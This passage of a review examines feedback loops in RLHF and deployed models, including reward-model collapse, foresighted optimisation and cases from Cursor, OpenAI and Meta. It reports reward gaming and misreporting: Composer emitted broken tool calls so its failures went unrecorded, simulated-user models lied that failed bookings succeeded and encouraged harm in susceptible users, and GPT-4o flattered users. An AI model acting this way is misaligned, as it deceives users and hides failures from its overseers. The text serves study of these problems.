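A small example shows why the second term can matter. Suppose responses differ only in their amount of detail, y, and their true value to raters is U(y) = 4y − y², which rises to 4 at y = 2 and then falls. The reward model can only give scores of the form wy, where w is a number. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is y²/4.

For a given w, the policy does best with y = 2w. If all its responses have detail y, retraining sets w to U(y)/y = 4 − y. Both conditions hold at y = 2.67 and w = 1.33, and the process settles there if the reward model changes gradually between rounds. The reward model then scores these responses at 3.56, which is their true value, so retraining leaves it unchanged. However, it still gives higher scores for more detail, even though raters would prefer less.

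The second term is y × dw/dy, which equals −y, because adding detail lowers the w that results from retraining. Including this term leads the policy to y = 1.6, where the true value is 3.84. Only the penalty keeps y from reaching 2.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for linear reward models with many features. Under their conditions, ordinary training moves the policy only along the direction set by the reward model's initial parameters, and it settles past the best point on that line. The best response overall may not be on the line.

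They call this kind of failure alignment collapse. In their account, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. An appendix instead says that retraining corrects the overestimate, but by then the policy is producing responses that the reward model overrates for some other reason. The appendix's description fits better with what labels normally do, since an accurate label on an overrated response should lower its score. In the example with detail, retraining neither reinforces nor corrects an overestimate, because the reward model scores the current responses correctly and is wrong only about different ones.

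### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term back into training, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). Calculating the term exactly is impractical because it requires inverting ∂²L/∂φ², a table with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. For a reward model with 100 million parameters, the table would have 10 quadrillion entries.

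Their first approximation replaces the table with the identity matrix, looks only at how training on a response would change that response's own score, and uses the current reward model instead of the retrained one. If the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the correction to the score r of a response is

−γ × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the response's true value, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. A similar formula for comparisons replaces r − U with the reward model's error in predicting which response the rater would choose.

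This "relaxed" version requires the true value, U, of every response it corrects. When γ × ‖∇r‖² equals 1, the corrected score is r − (r − U) = U, so the policy trains directly on the true value. If developers knew U for every response, they would not need a reward model.

The second approximation, called lookahead, avoids this by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high, so the method lowers the score further. The method assumes that updates based on other responses also indicate the error in this response's score.

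Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a language model with about 1 billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses, the method picked one, and the policy trained to imitate it. The simulated rater then compared that response with a reference response, and the reward model learned from the result. The researchers tested the finished policies on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tend to elicit common misconceptions, and used a larger language model as the judge.

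| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The first result is large, but the comparison was uneven. Relaxed FPO used the simulated rater's preferences about all eight responses before picking one, while standard training used a label only on the response it had already picked. A fairer test would have given standard training the same extra information. The 440 wins therefore don't show that the improvement came from anticipating the next reward model.

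Lookahead FPO had no such advantage, and its lead was much smaller. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. The test covers only the variation between questions, and each method was trained only once, so a different random seed could have changed the result. The lookahead method estimated the direction of the reward model's errors well, agreeing with the simulated rater about 93 per cent of the time.

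The choice of rater makes both results harder to interpret. The simulated rater was a fixed copy of the policy's starting language model, and it gave higher values to responses it was more likely to generate. Relaxed FPO may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. A comparison with the untrained starting model could have tested this, but the paper doesn't report one.

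The judge's instructions to punish confident falsehoods may also have favoured caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the standard policy correctly answered that none do, while the relaxed FPO policy replied that it couldn't provide information on such vaccines. On other questions, the relaxed policy's caution prevented errors. All three policies scored about 49 per cent on a general knowledge test, so FPO did not noticeably reduce other abilities.

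### Capacity, retained data and restarts

The two studies tested very different versions of the process, so they may not actually disagree about whether new data fix the reward model or make it worse.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Trained again from its initial checkpoint each round | Only the final layer changes |
| Comparisons | 1,000 new ones per round, with the option of keeping old ones | One new comparison per step, with no store of old ones |
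| Policy | Restarts from the base policy in the best designs | Always continues from its latest version |
| Measure of quality | The simulated rater's own score | Another model's judgement of truthfulness |

The language model experiment by Gauthier and colleagues used little old data and no restarts, like the designs that performed worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Gauthier and colleagues varied some of these choices in a smaller simulation, where the policy chose a point in ten dimensions and the true value was highest at one target. With standard training and a small neural network as the reward model, the policy first approached the target and then drifted away. Using a much larger network largely eliminated the drift, as did keeping the entire training history with the small network. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help.

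Wolf and colleagues also got their best results when they used all the data, and their results also improved with larger reward models. Together, the studies suggest that collapse is a risk of particular designs, not an inevitable result of repeating RLHF.

The benefit of old data depends on the reward model's capacity, and vice versa, as the example with detail shows. Suppose the developers add an equal number of old responses with y = 1 to the current ones with y = 2.67. A reward model that can only fit wy then settles on w = 1.54, which leads the policy to y = 3.08 and lowers the true value from 3.56 to 2.84. If the reward model can also fit a y² term, it can recover the true curve from the same data, and the policy moves to y = 1.6. Without the old responses, even this reward model couldn't learn where the curve bends, because all its data would be at one level of detail.

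Restarting the policy removes behavior it learned from earlier reward models, but doesn't add labels or correct the current reward model. A design that restarts can therefore avoid the worst failures with only the latest comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues found, and still improve when developers keep the older ones. Gauthier and colleagues did not test restarts, so nobody knows whether FPO would improve Wolf and colleagues' best design.

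### Does anticipating the reward model make a policy safer?

Gauthier and colleagues describe a foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting, because it would avoid responses whose scores will fall after retraining. They also write that responses receive a bonus if they push the reward model towards overrating them, and that flattery could be an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model. Either can happen, because F rewards the policy for a high score from the next reward model, and that score may not match the true value.

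In the example with detail, the two match. More generally, if a reward model is trained on numerical ratings by minimising squared error and can shift all its scores by the same amount, then after retraining its average score on the training responses equals their average rating. If the ratings are accurate, the policy then gains nothing on average from the reward model's errors.

The safeguard disappears if the reward model can't adjust this way. Suppose it must give two styles of response opposite scores, w for style A and −w for style B. A's true value is 1 and B's is −11. With ordinary training, the policy always uses A, retraining sets w to 1, and both the average score and the average true value are 1.

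If the policy uses style B 20 per cent of the time, the best fit becomes w = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Style A then scores 3 and style B scores −3, so the average score rises to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, while the average true value falls to 0.8 − 2.2 = −1.4. Ignoring any KL penalty, this mixture has the highest average score for a policy that takes retraining fully into account. Such a policy gives some terrible style B responses because training on their labels raises the score of style A.

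This reward model is artificially crude, but ordinary preference data also lack the safeguard, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. The incentive resembles that of a predictor that lowers its error by making people more predictable. It arises only if training includes the second term or an equivalent, and standard RLHF omits that term.

Relaxed FPO would not create this incentive in the example. When the policy uses only style A, style B has a score of −1 and a true value of −11, so the correction lowers B's score by 10γ. Relaxed FPO is an approximation that considers only each response's effect on its own score, so using bad responses to raise the scores of others has no benefit. It is safer than the exact method here because it uses the true value and ignores most of the policy's influence on the reward model.

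With real raters, the correction could only be as good as their judgements. If raters reward flattery, a flattering response isn't overrated by their standard, so FPO wouldn't discourage it. Developers who want to include the second term should therefore first check that a higher score after retraining corresponds to better responses by some independent measure.

### Stable reward models can still mislead

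Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated RLHF is a case of performative prediction, with the reward model as the predictor. A small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy, so the standard theorem doesn't guarantee that the process will reach a performatively stable reward model, one that retraining would leave unchanged.

Wolf and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.0001. At that weight, increasing the difference between two responses' scores by 0.001 would multiply their relative odds under the optimal policy by exp(10), or about 22,000. Each round ends long before the policy reaches that optimum, so limited training may do more than the KL penalty to keep the process steady.

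Wolf and colleagues also write that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised, but the example with detail contradicts this. The reward model with w = 1.33 is stable and scores the current responses exactly right, yet the policy gives more detail than raters like best. Developers therefore can't assume that training has gone well because the reward model has stopped changing. They also need labels on responses that the current policy rarely gives, such as shorter or less detailed ones.

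### What simulated raters leave out

With simulated raters, researchers can afford these experiments and check a policy at every stage, but quality then means whatever the simulated rater prefers. Wolf and colleagues' rater is a reward model trained to imitate people, so a policy could raise its score with responses that people would dislike. Agreement between the two models would then improve without any benefit to users.

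People are less consistent than simulated raters. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. Crowdworkers seldom checked facts and often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. New comparisons from the same people would not correct this preference, and a policy trained on them could learn to invent more links. Experiments with a simulated rater that never makes this mistake can't show how the preference would grow or fade over several rounds.

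In real projects, more than the policy changes between rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers retrained its reward models as new batches of comparisons arrived. On new batches from live conversations, the existing reward models did little better than chance. They improved on a batch once it joined the training data, but adding newer batches did little to improve their accuracy on older ones. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the rater and the source of instructions stayed the same, so what the reward model learned in one round remained relevant in the next. Where users and their requests keep changing, developers may need new comparisons just to maintain a reward model's accuracy, and the steady improvement over the four simulated rounds may be more than they can expect.

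## Feedback loops in deployed language models

When a company trains a model on its users' behaviour, the design of the product determines what data it gets, including which responses users see, which of their actions count as ratings and which records the company throws away. Much of the evidence about feedback loops comes from companies' accounts of their mistakes, so it covers only what they noticed and chose to publish.

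### Code suggestions that users never see

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs each time a programmer types or moves the cursor, for a total of more than 400 million runs a day, but the editor shows a suggestion only when the model's confidence is high enough. Cursor therefore has acceptance data only for the suggestions it showed.

In 2025 the company began describing how it trains the model on these records. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

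0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs data from the latest version of the model, so Cursor releases each version to users, collects their responses and trains the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

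If both models received the same requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Hiding 21 suggestions that users would have rejected would raise the old model's acceptance rate by 27 per cent, slightly less than the actual increase of 28 per cent. The new model has therefore probably learned to make better suggestions as well as to withhold bad ones.

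The two figures don't measure how many withheld suggestions would have been useful, whether the accepted code was correct, or whether programmers finished their work sooner. If the model underestimates its suggestions in a rare programming language, it will usually show none and so collect little data to correct the error. Cursor has an advantage over a bank because it could compare a withheld suggestion with what the programmer typed next.

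### Failures that escaped a label

Cursor also has a coding agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on benchmarks before releasing it. In A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions, the improved model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

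At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, which is a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command. Its Composer model learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward and let the model influence which of its failures were labeled.

Ordinary training could produce these broken calls without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Negative rewards make failed attempts less likely, while discarded examples have no direct effect. The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so some of the probability lost by failed attempts can go to broken calls.

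Suppose Composer fails 10 per cent of 1,000 easy tasks and 70 per cent of 1,000 hard ones. The records contain 800 failures in 2,000 tasks, or 40 per cent. If it then makes broken calls on 800 of the hard tasks, those tasks drop out of the records, leaving 240 failures in 1,200 tasks, or 20 per cent. The recorded failure rate halves, but Composer completes 960 tasks instead of 1,200. Training favoured the responses that made outcomes go missing, whereas missing outcomes are a side effect when a bank declines risky applicants.

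Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. A broken call is clearly a failure, so the developers could fill in the missing label themselves. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because asking one is sometimes the right response. It noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing code much less often, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

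Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's exploitation of its reward is less likely to go unnoticed with real users, because each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. That is true only if users' dissatisfaction reaches the developers. Here the data pipeline discarded one kind of failure and did not penalize the other, so the training scores alone would not have revealed either.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

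A reward can also spread a habit to situations where developers never applied the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. The word "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common.

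The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

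OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of these words rose by nearly the same relative amount in responses generated with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses.

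OpenAI describes a feedback loop based on these findings. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model uses the word more often. Developers then include some of its responses in the fine-tuning data, and the next model learns to use the word more often too.

The measurements show that the reward favoured these words and that examples containing them reached the fine-tuning data. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions is good evidence that the habit spread, although some other change in training could have affected both. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

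There is less evidence that reusing the model's responses strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. To test the full loop, OpenAI would have to train one model with the reused responses and another without them, but it reports no such comparison. In earlier experiments, training models repeatedly on their own outputs rarely amplified a trait, so the reuse may mainly have preserved what the reward had strengthened.

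OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit. The instruction makes users see the habit less often but doesn't change what the model has learned. Filtering worked here because researchers could search for particular words. They also found that the model habitually mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate. A tendency such as overconfidence would be much harder to find by searching for words.

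### User ratings and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI spent two days monitoring feedback, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this change and others, such as those to memory, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

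User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, users appeared to like the new version. OpenAI's other tests looked good too, but none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for tone found the model too sycophantic, and that managers chose it because users returned more often.

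If users rate agreeable answers too highly, an A/B test based on their ratings will have the same bias as training based on them. A bank has a similar problem when it tests a model only on loans its officers approved. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the release decision to a step of reinforcement learning, because the company keeps an update only if it improves the chosen measure. The comparison is useful, but one decision about a whole update provides far less information than ratings of millions of individual responses. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, although it also tested many smaller changes.

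How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, but it has not published a comparison of the update with and without them. OpenAI also rolled the update back quickly, so the episode provides little evidence about what would have happened if it had kept training on ratings of the new version.

Meta tested the effect of user feedback more directly. Users of its chatbot can give a response a heart, or Love reaction, but they do so for only about 0.1 per cent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each giving this reward a different weight alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

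| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight kept trying to end the exchange.

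The reward model treated every message without a Love reaction as a negative example, so it partly learned when people tend to react. Companies that treat copying an answer as approval have the same problem. Before the chatbot was trained on the reward model's scores, those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had been trained directly to increase Love reactions, so the test couldn't show how a chatbot trained that way would exploit the reward.

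### When a poorly served group leaves

People may stop using a language model that works badly for them, and so stop supplying data, like non-native speakers who give up on speech recognition. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this process without real users because they had no access to data from live products.

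In one experiment, a model continued news articles. The researchers treated right-leaning articles as the advantaged group and left-leaning ones as the disadvantaged group. In each of three rounds, the current model continued 5,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations, which nobody had rated. They reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts from 40 to 22 per cent over the rounds. They set this decline in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would leave in response to poor service.

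Preference bias here is the share of continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning, using a test set with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The disadvantaged group's share fell in every case.

| Training text | Start | After three rounds, continuing from the latest model | After three rounds, restarting from the base model |
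|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 55.9% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Model-written | 55.9% | 71.4% | 64.9% |

When training continued from the latest model, the share rose by 4 points with human text and by 15 or 16 points with the model's own text. Most of the increase therefore came from the model learning from its own writing. Restarting from the base model limited the damage, as it did in the experiments on repeated RLHF.

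A further test with the older Llama 2 7B makes it less clear that the shrinking group mattered. The model's right-leaning share started at 58.0 per cent. It rose to 74.0 per cent when the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts fell, to 74.6 per cent when that share stayed constant and the researchers used fresh prompts each round, and to 70.6 per cent when they reused the old prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the performative loop speeds up preference bias, but in this test the fresh prompts seem to have mattered more than the group's shrinking share.

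Disparate bias, a difference in how well the model serves two groups, fell instead. The researchers measured it using mathematics, with school problems as the advantaged group and olympiad problems as the disadvantaged one. As the model trained on its own solutions, the gap in accuracy narrowed because overall accuracy declined. For example, if accuracy fell from 60 to 40 per cent on school problems and from 20 to 12 per cent on olympiad problems, the gap would shrink from 40 to 28 points even though the model had become worse at both.

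Wang and colleagues propose rejection sampling to reduce preference bias. The model writes several responses to each prompt, with extra ones for the disadvantaged group, and a scoring rule selects which to use for training. On the news task, the score is

quality + 3 × similarity,

where similarity is 1 if the response is close enough to the article's real continuation and −1 otherwise. This method reduced bias more than the four alternatives they tested on news. On a second task, which measured how strongly models favoured factual over creative writing, it came second to keeping data from earlier rounds.

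The news version needs the original human text to score the model's responses, and developers who have that text could train on it directly. In a product where users' prompts have no human-written answers, developers would need another way to detect bias.

Repeated training on a model's own text doesn't always amplify bias. One preliminary experiment used DPO with preference pairs selected only for quality, and each round continued from the latest model. The share of right-leaning continuations fell slightly, from 63.1 to 61.3 per cent, and the text became more coherent.

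### When the model changes what people want

The discussion so far has treated people's preferences as fixed, even when the data describe them badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that can change those preferences. In its formal model, a person's cognitive state, written θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how the person judges the system's actions, and those actions can change it.

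In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would rate each later one 100. Showing him three would score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while showing him nothing would score 0. A system trained to maximise the ratings he gives at the time would therefore convert him. No rating is missing, and each accurately records what Bob thinks when he gives it, so collecting more labels would not solve the problem. Developers have to decide whether to count the ratings he gives before his conversion or the ones he gives after it.

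Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when developers learn his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people may not want, while others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. The researchers also point out that the same ratings could describe welcome influence, so the ratings alone aren't enough to determine which preferences should count.

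In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, where a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded this, while responding appropriately to the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the trained model and the original.

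The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set.

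These results show how training can lead a model to exploit users who reward harmful responses, but not how common such users are. The simulations mostly tested whether a model would exploit people's existing weaknesses, and did little to test whether it would change their preferences. In one task, the model's advice could lead users to do something harmful that they enjoyed, and they then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

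Later experiments with real people provide better evidence that conversations can change users' judgements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live study in which people who used a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated the model's responses more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. Training on their ratings would therefore reward the sycophancy that had affected their judgement.

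Talking to an AI can also make people more likely to choose AI for later conversations. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a stranger.

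In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, the share of 981 participants who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (participants could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to discuss personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to choose their topics, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics.

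The difference between topics is stronger evidence than the overall rise, because the study had no comparison group without AI. The study also has a selection problem, since its analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Among those included, 31.6 per cent of the personal-topic group favoured AI at the start, compared with 20.2 per cent of the impersonal-topic group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap, so differences in who dropped out may have contributed. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the results rely on what people said they would do. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on the changed preferences, so they tested only part of a feedback loop.

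Repeated use may change how people interact with language models more than personalisation does. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 992 people over five days, compared an ordinary model with versions personalised with participants' earlier conversations or survey answers. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mostly from repeated exposure, although personalisation did affect their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

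Some preferences seem to last despite heavier use of AI. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share using language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, but 92.0 per cent agreed that their original description still reflected their preferences. Showing people their words may have encouraged them to agree. Someone who still says they want honest answers may also have started rating flattering ones more highly.

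## Corrections for preference data and what each assumes

Developers can correct preference data by using existing labels differently or by changing which responses they label next. Both approaches accept people's judgements as given, so neither would protect someone like Bob, whose ratings matched his views both before and after a system changed his mind.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A reward model fits best the kinds of response that are most common in its training data, and an earlier policy wrote those responses. Ackermann and colleagues shift the fit towards the current policy without collecting new labels. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and πᵢ is the current one, a comparison between responses a and b to prompt x gets the weight

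[πᵢ(a | x) × πᵢ(b | x)] / [π₁(a | x) × π₁(b | x)].

If the current policy is ten times as likely to produce a pair of responses as the policy that generated the data, that pair counts ten times as much. This is inverse-propensity weighting with the current policy's response distribution as the target. The weight doesn't include the prompt's frequency or the rater's preferences because they are the same under both policies and cancel out.

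In principle, developers should recalculate the weights and retrain the reward model after every change to the policy. To save computing time, Ackermann and colleagues do so once every 100,000 training responses. Each time, they also make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reweighted reward model should be most accurate near that policy.

Weights can't add information that the labels lack. In the earlier example, a response's probability rises from a reference value of 0.001 to 0.75 because the reward model overrates it. A comparison between that response and an ordinary one would get a weight of about 188, and a comparison between two ordinary responses about 0.06. If two of 1,000 comparisons include the rare response, those two carry 86 per cent of the total weight, so the new reward model depends mostly on two ratings. The paper's upper limit on the reward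 model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest possible weight doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many comparisons.

Long responses make the weights far more extreme because small changes in each token's probability compound. For two responses of 106 tokens each, the length in one of the experiments, the pair's weight is 1.05²¹², or about 31,000, if the current policy makes every token 5 per cent more likely, and about 0.00002 if it makes every token 5 per cent less likely. A pair with the larger weight would count more than a billion times as much as a pair with the smaller one.

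Ackermann and colleagues prevent this in their language-model experiments by keeping each weight below 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. The two weights in the example become 1.002 and 0.989. Even a pair whose tokens had all become 40 per cent less likely would have a weight of 0.90. The reweighted reward model is therefore trained on almost the same mix of comparisons as an ordinary one.

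The method still did well on a summarisation task with a simulated rater, where a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for standard RLHF, averaged over three random seeds. The gain was smaller on a chatbot task, where a different small model improved from 66.1 to 69.5 per cent. Separate runs on the summarisation task show where the gain came from. The value function in the table is a network that predicts the policy's score during training.

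| Training method (one run each) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| Resetting the value function only | 60.0% |
| Moving the KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained after one retraining. The remaining point is smaller than the usual variation between seeds. A second retraining seems to have helped more, but the table has no run in which the reward model was retrained without weights. A fresh reward model might help even without weights, because its chance errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit.

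A toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane gives better evidence for the weights themselves. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights with a very small reward model, and the policy came close to the best point in three stages, while standard training stalled. The weights matter here because a small reward model can't be accurate everywhere, and they affect where it is accurate. A reward model that could fit human preferences everywhere would need them less, just as the flexible loan model learns both groups' default rates without weighting.

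### Staying close to the labelled responses

Developers can also accept that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar responses and keep the policy away from them. The KL penalty does this whatever the reward model's score. A pessimistic reward is more selective, because it lowers a score only where the score is uncertain. One version trains several reward models and uses

average score − k × disagreement between the models,

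where k sets the degree of caution. Another uses the lowest score.

Suppose five reward models score a rare response 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and all score ordinary responses 0. With β = 0.25, a policy trained on the first model's score gives the rare response 75 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the average score leaves it at 0.1 per cent, and one trained on the lowest score reduces it to about 3 in 10 million. If the response is really no better than the others, using the average or lowest score prevents a serious mistake and sacrifices almost nothing. But if it really deserves a 2, raters will almost never see it, so its score will stay wrong.

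Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a group of reward models improved the policy. They note that these methods address errors in the reward model but don't directly address the mismatch between old and new responses. Disagreement among the reward models is also an imperfect sign of error. If raters prefer answers with web links, every model trained on their choices will learn the same preference, and a pessimistic reward won't correct for it because the models agree. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, using the lowest score made little difference with the smaller reward models.

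Too strong a KL penalty also prevents some real improvements. When Ackermann and colleagues varied its weight in standard RLHF, 0.03 gave better summaries than the default of 0.05. No fixed weight did as well as their full method. Moving the reference lets the policy get further from the original model while keeping each step short, but the penalty no longer pulls it back towards that model. If the policy has stopped giving a good response by the time the reference moves, correcting that response's score later may not bring it back.

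### Seeking out uncertain responses

Exploration means deliberately producing responses whose quality is uncertain so that raters can judge them. Xie and colleagues do this with a short addition to DPO, called exploratory preference optimisation. In each round, the current policy writes one response to a prompt, the reference policy writes another, and a rater compares them. The next policy minimises

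DPO loss + α × Σ log π(ãᵢ | xᵢ),

where ãᵢ is the reference policy's response to prompt xᵢ and α sets the strength of exploration. The added term rewards the policy for making the reference's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else.

Suppose the reference gives each of two responses just under 50 per cent of the time and a third 0.1 per cent of the time. Raters have compared only the first two and like them equally. DPO's loss is the same whether the new policy gives those two 50 per cent each, or 5 per cent each and the third 90 per cent. Song and colleagues identified this as a weakness, but it is useful here because it lets the added sum decide between the policies. With one reference sample of each common response, that sum is about −1.4 for the first policy and −6.0 for the second, so training favours the second policy. Raters then see the third response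 often. If they dislike it, the DPO loss will reduce its probability in the next round.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly with

C × ln(number of possible policies) / ε².

C is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data set, so it doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. In the two-response example, where online DPO can fail for about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, C is at most 2.

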